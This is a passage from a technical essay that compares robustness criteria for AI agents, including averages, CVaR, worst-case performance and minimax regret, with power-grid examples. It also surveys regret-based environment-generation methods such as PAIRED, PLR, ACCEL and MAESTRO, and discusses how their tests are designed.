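| Agent B | 60 | 60 | 50 | 5 | 43.75 | 5 | 40 | 27.5 |
| Agent C | 75 | 65 | 40 | 4 | 46 | 4 | 25 | 22 |

A has the best average, B has the best worst case and the best worst half, and C has the smallest maximum regret. B ranks above C on worst case because of a single point in a week when nobody could have scored more than 10, and the other three weeks don't affect that ranking.

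CVaR is a family of criteria, one for each value of α. It equals the average at α = 100 percent and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards zero. In this table, B comes first for every α up to 85 percent, C between 85 and 89 percent, and A above 89 percent. Anyone who sets α after seeing the results can therefore choose which of the three comes first.

Now add a fifth week, with unusually strong sunshine, in which the best achievable return is 100 and the agents get 90, 80 and 40. The largest regrets become 50 for A, 40 for B and 60 for C. By minimax regret C drops from first place to last and B takes the lead, although no agent has changed and the first four results stand. The ranking depends on where the list of conditions ends. (A still has the best average and B the best worst case, but a different fifth week could have upset those too.)

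Regret also depends on what other policies can do. In the four-week example, if somebody found a way to score 85 with a line down, where 60 had seemed the limit, C's largest regret would rise to 45 while B's stayed at 40. B would then overtake C, even though neither policy's scores had changed.

### An average needs weights

An open-ended environment may have a countably infinite set of conditions, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, as the set of all programs can. A tester can't give every condition in such a set the same probability, even with no reason to favour any of them. If that probability were zero, the total would be zero, and if it were greater than zero, the total would be infinite. The total has to be one, so no uniform distribution exists.

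The tester might instead average over the first n conditions and let n grow. The average then depends on the order of the conditions. An agent that succeeds in exactly the even-numbered conditions scores one half, but if the tester reorders the list so that two odd-numbered conditions come before each even-numbered one, the same agent scores one third.

So the weights have to be unequal, and if they add up to one, some finite list of conditions carries at least 99 percent of the total. If returns lie between 0 and 100, the agent's performance in the infinitely many remaining conditions can change its average by at most one point. In practice, an average over an infinite set is therefore a score on a long but finite benchmark, whose contents depend on how someone set the weights.

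Weighting every task equally is less neutral than it looks, even on a finite set. Suppose each day is either calm or stormy, and an agent must predict the third day from the first two, with all eight possible three-day sequences weighted equally. Whatever the first two days are, one sequence continues with a calm day and one with a stormy day, so either prediction is right in one case out of two. Every prediction rule therefore has an average accuracy of exactly one half.

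The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) summarises the result for search and optimisation, which is that all algorithms that satisfy certain conditions perform identically on average over all problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates the uniform assumption behind such results with a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. Under that assumption, the sky is as likely to be green as blue tomorrow.

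The no-free-lunch theorems assume a distribution under which the past carries no information about the future. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that real problems share a great deal of structure. For example, a power grid will obey the same laws of electricity next year as this year. The theorems are therefore a good argument against weighting all tasks equally, though they don't determine which weights to use instead, and they give little reason to conclude that no agent can be robust in general.

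Legg and Hutter made the best-known proposal in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They weight each environment by its simplicity. Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes environment μ on some fixed reference computer. The score of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ(π),

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit description. The justification is Occam's razor: an agent that has to guess what world it is in should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits its observations. No program can compute K in general, so Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition of intelligence and leave practical tests to later work.

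Υ gives too much weight to simple environments to be a good definition of robustness. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at 100 or below almost completely determine the score. A game described by Legg and Hutter shows what this means. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them one by one. The player wins each note by saying yes, until the 13th round, when saying yes gets the player shot. Legg and Hutter consider yes the most intelligent answer in that round, given what the player knows, though not the most successful one.

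That is a fair claim about intelligence, but a grid operator worries mainly about round 13. The score would also understate the damage, because rewards in this framework are never negative, so a player who is shot loses only the last eight notes.

The weights also depend on the reference computer. Changing it adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for reasonable machines. But a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, for any computable policy, the weights can be chosen to bring the policy's score as close as desired to the maximum. These weights strongly favour an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from the policy. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its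 own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

Such machines are contrived, and the result does not show that two natural ones would give very different weights. Still, a preference for simple environments does not determine the weights until someone also justifies a choice of machine.

One way to compare policies without weighting the environments is to reject any policy if another does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that this rule rejects nothing over all computable environments, because every policy, however foolish, is the best one in some environment.

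### Impossible conditions and guessing games

The worst case and the largest regret require no weights, which makes them attractive when D is unknown. But on an unbounded set, a single condition can decide the whole comparison.

If the table included a week in which every agent lost its connection to the grid and scored 0, all three would have a worst case of 0 and tie. Any sufficiently rich set of conditions contains an unsolvable condition like this. Leximin, a tie-breaker from decision theory, compares the second-worst results, then the third-worst, and so on. This works on a finite list, but with infinitely many unsolvable conditions there is always another zero to compare, so the tie never breaks. CVaR has a milder version of this problem, since all agents tie if unsolvable conditions make up the entire worst share α.

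Measuring robustness by regret keeps impossible conditions from affecting the comparison between policies. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) points out that in such a condition the best achievable return is no higher than any other policy's, so every policy has zero regret.

Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, show the same contrast in a problem about evidence. A person thinks a claim is 50 percent likely to be true and receives one favourable signal, whose reliability could be anywhere from 50 percent (worthless) to 100 percent. A worst-case reasoner assumes the signal is worthless and stays at 50 percent. A minimax-regret reasoner minimises the largest possible squared error relative to someone who knows the reliability. For a belief a, that error is the greater of (1 − a)² and (a − ½)², which is smallest at a = ¾, so this reasoner moves to 75 percent.

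But regret also fails to separate agents when they can only guess. Suppose an agent can pull one of k levers. One lever pays 1, the others pay nothing, and the agent has no clue which is which. Someone who knew the right lever would get 1. For any policy, there is at least one arrangement in which it picks the right lever with probability 1/k or less, so its regret there is at least 1 − 1/k. If k can be any number, every agent's worst-case regret comes arbitrarily close to 1, the largest possible value, and all agents tie again. If the prize also grows with k, worst-case regret is infinite. The same problem arises in the grid when one of k unmonitored switches is stuck and there is time to inspect only one.

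An agent that guesses at random has a regret of 1 − 1/k for each k. This rises with k, so no condition is its worst. Agents can still be compared in principle by using the supremum, the smallest number that no regret exceeds, instead of the maximum. But a program that searches for the worst condition will always find a slightly worse one.

A range can contain infinitely many cases without causing these problems. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) shows that, for policymakers choosing between treatments, the minimax regret on a grid of sample points converges to the true value as the grid gets finer. Something similar should hold for electricity demand between zero and a known peak, provided that small changes in demand have small effects. This reasoning no longer applies when the range is unbounded or its bounds are unknown.

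### What minimax regret guarantees

When the set of conditions is known, minimax regret better deserves to be called robustness than the other criteria, and Dennis and colleagues give the clearest reason. Suppose there are six policies and five conditions, and a return of 75 or more is a success. The first policy gets 75 in every condition. Each of the other five gets 100 in four conditions and 0 in the remaining one, and each fails in a different condition. However the conditions are weighted, the expected returns of those five policies have a mean of 80, so at least one of them always has a higher expected return than the policy that never fails. Under minimax regret, the first policy is best because its maximum regret is 25, while each of the others has a maximum regret of 100.

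The worst-case rule passes that test, but it can penalize a policy for a small loss in one condition despite a large gain in another. For example, a policy that scores 0 in both of two conditions ranks above one that scores 100 in one and −1 in the other.

The general theorem concerns tasks with a sharp line between success and failure. Suppose the gap between the lowest-return success and the highest-return failure is wider than the spread of returns within either class, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Then every minimax-regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible. This is because the assumed policy's return is always in the same class as the best achievable return, so its regret is always smaller than the gap. A policy that fails in a solvable condition has regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot minimize maximum regret.

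*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to changes in the task distribution. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes, and in 99 percent of the training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner comes within one percentage point of the best average, so training that stops within a point of the best may well produce it. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 percent of later mazes, this mouse will usually fail to find it.

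Such a mouse can't have a low maximum regret, because a single maze with the cheese elsewhere is enough to make it high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret value is also within ε of the best achievable average under every distribution over the listed conditions, so we don't need to know D. The theorem assumes a finite set of conditions, an agent that can tell which one it is in, and a correct reward signal even in the rare ones. If the agent can't tell which condition it is in, the bound loosens by the smallest regret any single policy could achieve.

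How would anyone find a minimax-regret policy? Dennis and colleagues set up a game with three players. An adversary chooses the condition θ, a protagonist π^P acts in it, and an antagonist π^A acts in the same condition for comparison. The protagonist tries to reduce the difference in return,

V_θ(π^A) − V_θ(π^P),

while the other two try to increase it. Their theorem says that if the three are in a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing strategy alone, and if the antagonist and adversary are *jointly* giving their best response to the protagonist, then the protagonist's policy is a minimax-regret policy. The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as one player. That leaves a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the classical minimax theorem applies.

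The word "jointly" matters because, without that requirement, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every condition, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is bad. Suppose both agents follow the same policy, which crosses an empty room but gets stuck at any wall, and the adversary always builds an empty room. The adversary gains nothing by adding walls, since both agents would fail alike, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning about walls, since there are none. This is an equilibrium, even though the protagonist cannot solve any maze.

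The theorem also assumes that the players reach equilibrium. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the guarantee with the same condition, so that the agent can solve all solvable levels if the rewards have the right structure and the players reach equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, consider reaching equilibrium unlikely for agents built from neural networks, because the minimax theorem requires a mathematical shape (convex for one player, concave for the other) that neural networks do not have. Their method provably converges, but only to a locally optimal policy and only for a finite set of conditions.

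Researchers already use regret outside those limits. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to training environments that a language model writes as programs. It estimates the best achievable return from the agent's own results when the agent gets a hint. If the programs can be any length, the finite-game argument no longer applies.

### When learning stops at the bound

In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Michael Beukman and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that an agent can satisfy the minimax regret criterion and still be useless in almost every environment.

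Suppose that some mazes are T-shaped corridors with a goal in one arm. The agent cannot see which arm, and gets +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Its best policy is to toss a coin, for an expected return of 0. Someone who knew the answer would get 1, so the agent has a regret of 1 that training cannot remove. In the other, ordinary mazes, the agent can see its surroundings and gets 0.9 for reaching the goal. An agent that never solves an ordinary maze has a regret of at most 0.9 there. The largest regret is therefore 1 whether or not the agent can solve ordinary mazes, so the two cases are equally good under minimax regret.

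Training makes the indifference worse, because an adversary that looks for the highest regret keeps choosing T-shaped corridors, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and rarely chooses ordinary mazes, where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Their remedy is to solve a series of games:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy, and note which conditions the adversary uses.
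2. Freeze the agent's behaviour for every history of observations that can arise in those conditions.
3. Let the adversary choose among the remaining conditions, and let the agent improve its behaviour for all other histories.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every condition.

Regret stays the same in the conditions already dealt with, and the largest regret never rises, either among the remaining conditions or over the full set. The result is called a Bayesian level-perfect policy.

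Recomputing the minimax-regret choice whenever the agent sees something new can greatly increase its regret. Suppose the world is either X or Y, and the agent sees a clue that is right 99 percent of the time before it has to bet $100 on which world it is in. Trusting the clue earns $98 on average in either world, for a regret of $2. If the agent instead recomputes after seeing the clue, treating both worlds as still possible but ignoring their probabilities, it hedges by tossing a coin, and its regret is $100. Freezing by history avoids this problem because any choice that an earlier game depended on stays fixed in later games.

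In one experiment, the agent had to find the right lever among 64, earning +1 for the right one and −1 for any other. The answer was visible in some conditions and hidden in others, where the rewards were ten times as large. A random guess in the hidden version has an expected return of about −9.7, and so a regret of 19.7. In the visible version, regret can't exceed 2, even if the agent pulls a wrong lever. As expected, a standard regret-based method trained almost entirely on hidden levers. It reached the best possible success rate on those, one in 64, but failed on visible ones. The refined method did equally well on hidden levers and perfectly on visible ones.

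The gap was also large in simulated robots that had to either walk under disturbances or guess an arbitrary action. With no disturbance, an ant-like robot scored −50 after standard regret training and 257 after the refined version, and a two-legged walker scored 126 and 344. The gap was smaller in a maze experiment where the adversary could blindfold the agent. The standard method trained almost entirely on blindfolded runs, but its agent still learned to solve many of the test mazes.

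Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to have regret that training cannot remove. They say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could often do well on every level, and partly because crude estimates of regret happened to hide it. An open-ended environment is more likely to contain hidden information, so the objection should matter more there. The remedy suits such an environment poorly, because the procedure ends only when the adversary has used every condition and the proofs assume a finite set.

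### Choosing a criterion where failure is costly

The more cautious a criterion is, the more it depends on testers having included every condition. Suppose that an agent that helps run a grid earns returns between 0 and 100, and that the conditions its testers left out have a total probability of 1 percent. The average can then be wrong by at most 1 point. CVaR over the worst fraction α of returns can be wrong by at most 1/α points, which is 2 points for the worst half and 20 for the worst 5 percent. The worst case and the largest regret can be wrong by the full 100, however rare the omitted conditions are.

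The average is the right criterion for costs that recur and add up, such as the use of expensive generators, provided that the operator has good estimates of how often each condition occurs. It is a bad criterion for blackouts. Agent A's average of 48.75 does not show that the agent collapses when a line is down.

Worst-case performance is a good measure when there is a finite list of cases and failure on any of them is unacceptable, as with the grid planners' list of single-line losses. It stops being useful once the list includes a case that no agent could survive. A tester who removes such cases is already reasoning about what is achievable, which is the idea behind regret.

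Regret is a problem in a safety setting because it measures missed return rather than harm. B's largest regret comes from the mild week, when it scores 60 out of a possible 100 and presumably no customer notices. Much of this problem disappears if the operator counts any score below 20 as a blackout and grades each week pass or fail. A then has a regret of 1, because it fails the week with a line down when passing was possible. B and C have a regret of 0, because no agent could have passed the storm week. The sunny fifth week, which reversed the ranking before, now changes nothing because all three agents pass it. The threshold still matters (at 45, C fails too), but engineers and regulators can use evidence to debate it.

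Regret has a second weakness, which is harder to remove. It depends on the best achievable return, which in practice people estimate from the best policy they have. A disturbance that defeats every existing agent then looks impossible to handle, so its estimated regret is zero and it drops out of the comparison, even if a better agent could have withstood it. Such disturbances are among the most important to keep in safety work.

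CVaR is a reasonable compromise if the operator fixes α in advance and knows how often bad weeks occur. Without storm frequencies, a tail average computed from Dmitruka and Freivalds's grid files would describe the worst demand patterns rather than the worst weeks.

Caution also lowers the average score. In the original table, B averages 5 points a week less than A, and C averages 2.75 less. Che and colleagues find that caution also slows learning. A minimax-regret reasoner with n signals from a source of fixed, real reliability eventually finds the truth, but its error shrinks like e^(−C√n), whereas the error of an observer who knew the reliability would shrink exponentially in n. Doubling the exponent therefore takes the reasoner four times as much data, rather than twice as much. Even this result assumes a closed and bounded set of possible sources.

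For a finite list of disturbances, the best-supported standard is pass-or-fail regret, which requires the agent to survive every listed condition that any known method can survive. On an open-ended list, this standard is too strict to separate real agents. Each agent will eventually fail in a condition that another would have survived, and its largest regret then stays at 1 however often it fails afterward. To distinguish an agent that fails once from one that fails constantly, the operator has to count failures, and must weight the conditions because there are infinitely many.

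## Training on generated conditions

Minimax regret and CVaR can rank finished agents, but a developer also needs a way to produce an agent that ranks well. The usual approach is to train an agent on a huge range of program-generated conditions, in the hope that learning to handle them will prepare it for conditions it has never seen. Those might be new draws from the same generator or conditions the generator could not have produced. Success on new draws is useful, but an open-ended environment will also produce conditions of the second kind.

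Dennis and colleagues named this field unsupervised environment design because a program, rather than a person, chooses the conditions. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers developed it mostly on mazes, simulated robots and racing games. Their methods differ mainly in how the program chooses what the agent practises next.

### Random and worst-case generation

The simplest method, domain randomisation, picks every free setting at random. It takes little work, but it rarely produces structured environments. Randomly scattered blocks, for example, seldom form a long corridor with dead ends, so an agent can usually reach the goal by walking almost straight towards it. When Dennis and colleagues tested agents trained this way in two hard, hand-designed mazes, Labyrinth and Maze, the agents never reached the goal.

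An adversary trained to make the conditions as hard as possible soon makes them impossible. In mazes, it walls off the goal. Dennis and colleagues also let an adversary apply forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged robot, and over 300 rounds of training they raised the limit on those forces from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it. From then on, the adversary held the robot's return at zero, and the robot learned nothing more.

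### PAIRED

PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020, rewards the adversary for regret instead. It puts their game between a protagonist, an antagonist and an adversary into practice by repeating four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze one object at a time, placing the agent, then the goal, then the blocks.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at it.
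3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. A learning update moves the protagonist towards lower regret, and the antagonist and the adversary towards higher regret.

Impossible mazes have zero regret, so the adversary gets no reward for generating them. If agents get more reward for reaching the goal quickly, the adversary also has an incentive to start with easy mazes. Suppose the protagonist fails in two mazes, and the antagonist gets a reward of 0.9 in the short one and 0.6 in the long one. The short maze then has the higher estimated regret, so the adversary gets more reward for generating it until the protagonist can solve it.

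PAIRED's protagonist reached the goal in 40 percent of runs in Labyrinth and 18 percent in Maze. Agents trained against the worst-case adversary reached it in 10 percent and 0 percent. These percentages are rough because the 50 runs behind each one came from only five separately trained agents. The ranking is more convincing because PAIRED's lead grew as the mazes got harder.

The adversary turned out to be the weak part of this method. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the adversary in a car-racing game often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The adversary also learns through many small updates, so it reacts slowly when the protagonist changes.

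### Replay and mutation

Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws conditions at random rather than from a trained adversary. It scores each condition by how much the agent might still learn from it and stores the highest-scoring ones. Before each episode, it replays a stored condition with probability p and otherwise draws a new one. PLR reacts faster than PAIRED because it updates a condition's score as soon as the agent has replayed it.

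The original version trained the agent on both new and replayed conditions. Jiang and colleagues proved that, if the scores are true regrets and training reaches equilibrium, the agent's largest regret is within 2(1 − p)B of the minimax value, where p is the fraction of episodes that are replays and B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. If half the episodes are replays, the bound is B, which every policy satisfies. If 95 percent are replays, it is a tenth of B. They therefore changed the method to train the agent only on replays and use new conditions only to find candidates for storage. Under the same assumptions, the agent's largest regret then equals the minimax value. In their experiments, the change also improved results on unfamiliar mazes, although the agent learned from less data.

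PLR can only store mazes that were generated at random. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, creates new mazes by mutating stored ones. After the agent has trained on a stored maze, ACCEL makes a few random edits, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal. It then tests the agent on the edited maze and stores that maze if its estimated regret is high. ACCEL can start with empty rooms and produce complex mazes through many small edits.

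After about 350 million training steps, ACCEL's agents solved nearly all the standard test mazes, measured by the interquartile mean, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the results. PLR's agents solved less than 80 percent. For walking robots, ACCEL produced terrain about as complex as POET's, with less than 0.05 percent as many environment interactions as POET used.

ACCEL assumes that small edits change regret only a little. This is often true in mazes, but one block can close the last route to the goal and reduce regret to zero. Power grids have many of these abrupt changes, since disconnecting one line can cut off a town's supply.

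### Stand-ins for regret

All these methods must estimate regret, because nobody knows the best achievable return in most conditions. PLR and ACCEL base their estimates on the agent's value function, which forecasts the return the agent will get. Positive value loss averages how far results exceed the forecast, counting shortfalls as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) subtracts the forecast from the highest return the agent has achieved in that condition.

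Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, and the agent sees only a small part of each maze, so it predicts a return of 0.7 in all of them. MaxMC gives a score of 0.3 to a maze the agent always solves, where its true regret is 0, and −0.7 to a solvable maze it has never solved, where its true regret is 1. Choosing mazes by this score therefore returns the agent to the one it has already mastered.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether this happens in practice. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates around obstacles using laser range readings. They took the best agent PLR had trained there, collected 2,500 maps on which its success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and compared each map's scores with the agent's results. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate and was unrelated to how much the agent could still learn.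 Positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that it also favoured maps the agent had already solved. The researchers suspect that the agent's forecasts are poor because it sees so little of its surroundings.

On average over training, agents already succeeded in 84 to 97 percent of attempts at the conditions stored by PLR and ACCEL, so they learned almost nothing from most of their practice.

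Rutherford and colleagues' alternative scores a condition by p(1 − p), where p is now the agent's success rate in it. The factor p measures how often the agent gets a success to learn from, and 1 − p measures how much it could improve. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result. It peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, works as follows with its default settings:

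1. Draw 5,000 random conditions and run the agent in all of them.
2. Keep the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p).
3. Train for 50 updates, taking half of each batch from the kept conditions and half from new random ones.
4. Discard the kept conditions and start again.

Among all the conditions drawn, the median success rate was 99 percent and the average score was only 0.01. The kept conditions had an average score of 0.22 and a success rate of 59 percent. Conditions that gave useful practice were evidently rare in random draws, but a direct search could find them.

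Rutherford and colleagues also changed how agents are tested. Researchers had usually reported averages over a few hand-made mazes, but the choice of mazes is arbitrary and the averages reveal little about an agent's worst results. The new test runs each agent ten times in each of 10,000 random solvable conditions. It then reruns the agent in the few percent of conditions where it did worst and reports the success rate from those reruns, which is a conditional value at risk (CVaR).

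The second round is necessary because some conditions look bad only through bad luck. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time in every one of 10,000 conditions. In the 100 conditions where it scored lowest over the first ten runs, its success rate would be only about 58 percent. In the second round, its success rate in those same conditions would be about 90 percent.

In JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar success rates over the full 10,000 maps, but Sampling for Learnability did clearly better on the maps where each agent did worst. It also beat random generation when four robots shared a map, which the older methods did not. In the standard mazes, most methods again scored about the same on the hand-made tests but differed on each agent's worst mazes. Nearly all the differences disappeared in an easier set of mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, so the choice of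 method matters mainly when some conditions are hard.

Rutherford and colleagues also trained agents on exact regret, which is 1 − p in a solvable pass-or-fail condition. These agents did about as well as those trained on p(1 − p), so the earlier results don't discredit regret itself. When the sampled maps included impossible ones, training on 1 − p worked badly because that score gave the impossible maps the highest priority.

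Learnability suits only tasks with a pass-or-fail result and no randomness in the environment, and it requires extra simulation. It also can't distinguish an impossible condition from one that the agent has not solved yet. If the agent's true success rate is 5 percent, it has about a 60 percent chance of failing ten attempts out of ten, which gives the condition a score of zero. A week on a power grid that an agent survives 999 times in 1,000 scores about 0.001, so training would soon neglect it, even though the remaining failure may be the one that matters most to a grid operator.

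### What followed in 2025

Researchers have since worked on both the scores and the search. Monette and colleagues have the adversary assign a probability to every stored condition and shift probability towards those with high scores. An added term rewards the adversary for spreading probability across conditions. Their convergence proof assumes that the stored conditions stay fixed, but the practical version usually replaces low-scoring conditions with new ones, so the proof does not cover it.

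In the standard mazes, a program can compute the shortest route and therefore the true regret. Using regret there, their method did much better than any other method on Rutherford and colleagues' worst-case test. In XLand-Minigrid, which has millions of small tasks and no practical way to compute regret, it did best with learnability. Regret therefore seems to be a good training signal where it can be calculated, which is rarely possible outside simple simulations.

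To improve the regret estimate, *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a second quantity to positive value loss, the error a separate model makes when predicting what the agent will observe next. It also gives a condition extra credit if the agent's estimated regret in other conditions falls after it trains on that one. With half as many updates as ACCEL, TRACED had a better average over 12 test mazes, and training took about 14 hours instead of 27. On six walking terrains, after equal training, it averaged 90 out of a possible 300, against ACCEL's 50. Its scores were still negative on terrain with stairs or pits.

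Rewarding prediction error is risky in an open-ended environment, because pure noise, such as television static, also produces prediction error but teaches the agent nothing. The mazes and terrains in the experiments don't test for this problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether generated conditions would stop their mouse from learning to run to the corner instead of the cheese. When mazes were generated at random, the mouse learned to go to the cheese only once the cheese was away from the corner in about 10 percent of training mazes. The regret-based methods needed 1 percent or less, because they detected the rare mazes where the mouse failed and trained it on them again. ACCEL with exact regret worked even when the cheese was away from the corner in only one maze in 100,000.

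The methods did worse when they had to estimate regret in a harder game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training mazes mostly had few keys and many chests, while test mazes had many keys and few chests. The mouse rarely did well in the unusual mazes by chance, so the best recorded return was too low and the estimated regret was too small. ACCEL did worse than random generation in this game, apparently because its greater freedom to search helped it follow the misleading estimates.

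### Varying opponents and goals

The difficulty of a condition can depend on who else is in it. An empty arena is dangerous against an opponent who attacks head-on, while winding corridors may favour a defensive one. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four arenas and three opponents. The arena and the opponent with the highest average regrets have a regret of 0.4 when paired, but another pair has 0.6. A program that chooses the arena and opponent separately, by average regret, will miss the pair with the higher regret.

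MAESTRO therefore searches over pairs of opponents and arenas. Its opponents are frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training, each with its own store of arenas. It usually picks the opponent whose store contains the arena with the highest estimated regret, but every opponent has some chance of being picked, so the agent does not forget how to play against the others. As in the later version of PLR, the agent learns only from replayed arenas.

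Samvelyan and colleagues tested the agents on 13 hand-made arenas for a laser-tag game and 21 tracks based on Formula 1 circuits. MAESTRO's agents did better overall than those of six rival methods. On a selection of four arenas and three tracks, they also beat specialists trained only on the arena or track being tested, for the same number of updates, although MAESTRO had never trained on any of them. Varied training evidently helped more than practice on the test environment. However, the opponents were agents trained by the rival methods in the same simulators, so the result is little evidence of how MAESTRO's agents would do against a human driver or a different style of program.

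DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the tasks as well as the surroundings. Samvelyan and colleagues note that it used hand-written rules to select conditions for both training and testing, whereas MAESTRO uses regret.

Raw rewards are not comparable between games with different goals. In an invented example, an agent scores 10 in a game where the best possible score is 12, and 40 in a game where it is 400. If a tester adds the scores, the second game makes up most of the total. Dividing each score by the best possible one gives 83 and 10 percent, which is a fairer summary. In a generated game, however, the best possible score may be unknown. The tester then has to divide by the best score so far, which can change when a better agent is tested, as with regret.

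*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) also studies tasks and surroundings in combination. When a generator picked a task and a layout independently, only 2.7 percent of the pairs were solvable. The task may, for example, require an object that the layout puts out of reach. PLR and ACCEL beat random generation by a wide margin, which *Beyond Fixed Tasks* attributes to their filtering out the impossible pairs. Much of their advantage may therefore come from avoiding wasted practice rather than finding especially instructive challenges.

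### Do the tests leave the generator's space?

Papers in this field often describe their tests as "unseen" or "out of distribution". In a large space, "unseen" means very little, because almost every new draw is unseen, even one from the same generator used in training. If each of ACCEL's 350 million training steps had taken place in a different maze, the agent would still have seen fewer than one in 10⁴² of the possible layouts on a 13-by-13 board. It is more informative to compare what varied in training with what was new in the test.

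| Test | Varied in training | New in the test | Could the generator have produced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues, Four Rooms | Positions of blocks, goal and agent | An orderly layout | Yes, though it is an unlikely draw |
| Rutherford and colleagues, 10,000 conditions | Random maps | More random maps | Yes |
| Monette and colleagues, Craftax (a survival game) | Random worlds | More random worlds | Yes |
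| Samvelyan and colleagues, racing | Curves through random points, past opponents | Formula 1 circuits, rival agents | Perhaps not, but the physics is the same |
| Parker-Holder and colleagues, large mazes | Blocks on a small board | A 51-by-51 board | No, but the rules are the same |
| Dennis and colleagues, one-legged robot | Forces on the joints | Mass and friction | No |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, no informative mazes | Layouts with the cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | No, unless edits can move the cheese |

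Rutherford and colleagues' test is the most careful of these. It draws new conditions from the generator, so it gives strong evidence about rare failures under conditions the generator can produce, but no evidence about other conditions.

The large mazes go beyond training, and success rates there are low. Cho and colleagues report that TRACED's agents solved 27 percent of mazes on a 51-by-51 board and ACCEL's solved 20 percent. The results varied by more than 20 points either way between training runs, so they don't establish which method is better. On a 100-by-100 board, the figures were 10 and 12 percent respectively. A large maze is hard for any agent that sees only a few cells at a time, so measuring how much of the difficulty comes from novelty would require a comparison agent trained on large mazes. The results show that some skill carries over, since the agents had never trained on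 a board anywhere near that size.

The robot experiment comes closer to testing robustness in an open-ended environment, because the test changed settings that the adversary did not control. Agents trained by PAIRED coped better with new masses and friction than agents trained against the worst-case adversary. But the test conditions were only partly new, because forces that resisted the robot's movement during training had much the same effect as extra weight.

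The mouse experiment shows what happens without such an overlap. When the generator put the cheese in the corner of every maze, regret-based selection could not find an informative maze, even if the walls varied more. ACCEL avoided the wrong goal only when its edits could move the cheese. This is a harsh test, because always going to the corner worked perfectly well in training. But a designer who has overlooked a setting will often leave the agent in this position.

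The evidence supports a limited version of the central claim. Training on a wide range of generated conditions helps an agent with new combinations of the settings that the generator varies, and often with larger or more orderly versions of them. Few studies have tested conditions that depend on a setting the generator lacks, and their results are mixed. Lv and colleagues similarly found that examples of one kind of disturbance mostly helped language models with that kind alone.

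The best reply is to build a broader generator. SPADE, a 2026 method in which a language model writes training environments as programs, can vary far more than the positions of walls. A broad enough generator might teach an agent to investigate whatever it meets, which could help even under rules that no program had included. A developer could check this by withholding a whole type of change from training, such as every program with a faulty sensor, and then testing the agent on that type. Testing it on another 10,000 programs drawn from the same model would not answer the question.

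### What counts as solvable

Rutherford and colleagues remove impossible maps before testing. This is sensible, but somebody has to define "solvable", and the definition affects the score.

For a single robot, a map counts as solvable if a route leads from the start to the goal. For four robots, the check covers each robot's route separately. The robots are half a metre wide and a corridor one cell across is a metre wide, so two robots that meet head-on have no clearance to pass each other. A map could therefore pass the check even though the robots cannot all get through, and the test would count the result as a failure of the agents.

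A filter can also discard conditions that an agent could survive, and these errors are harder to notice because the score doesn't include the excluded conditions. On a power grid, whether an agent can survive a disturbance depends on which actions it is allowed to take. Dmitruka and Freivalds, for example, allowed only 219 switching actions. A week that an agent couldn't survive with those actions might be survivable with a different switch, or if the operator may cut power to one district to save the rest. Nobody can search all the sequences of actions, so a filter would have to rely on a limited solver and would discard some weeks that a better solver could survive. A developer can reduce the damage by publishing how many conditions the filter removed and why, and by keeping them to test again when agents have better solvers or more actions.

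## Coverage: what it means to have tested enough

After deciding which conditions belong in a test, a developer must decide how many to run. Testers often answer this with a coverage figure, the share of a space of conditions that their tests have reached. That figure depends on how they describe the space.

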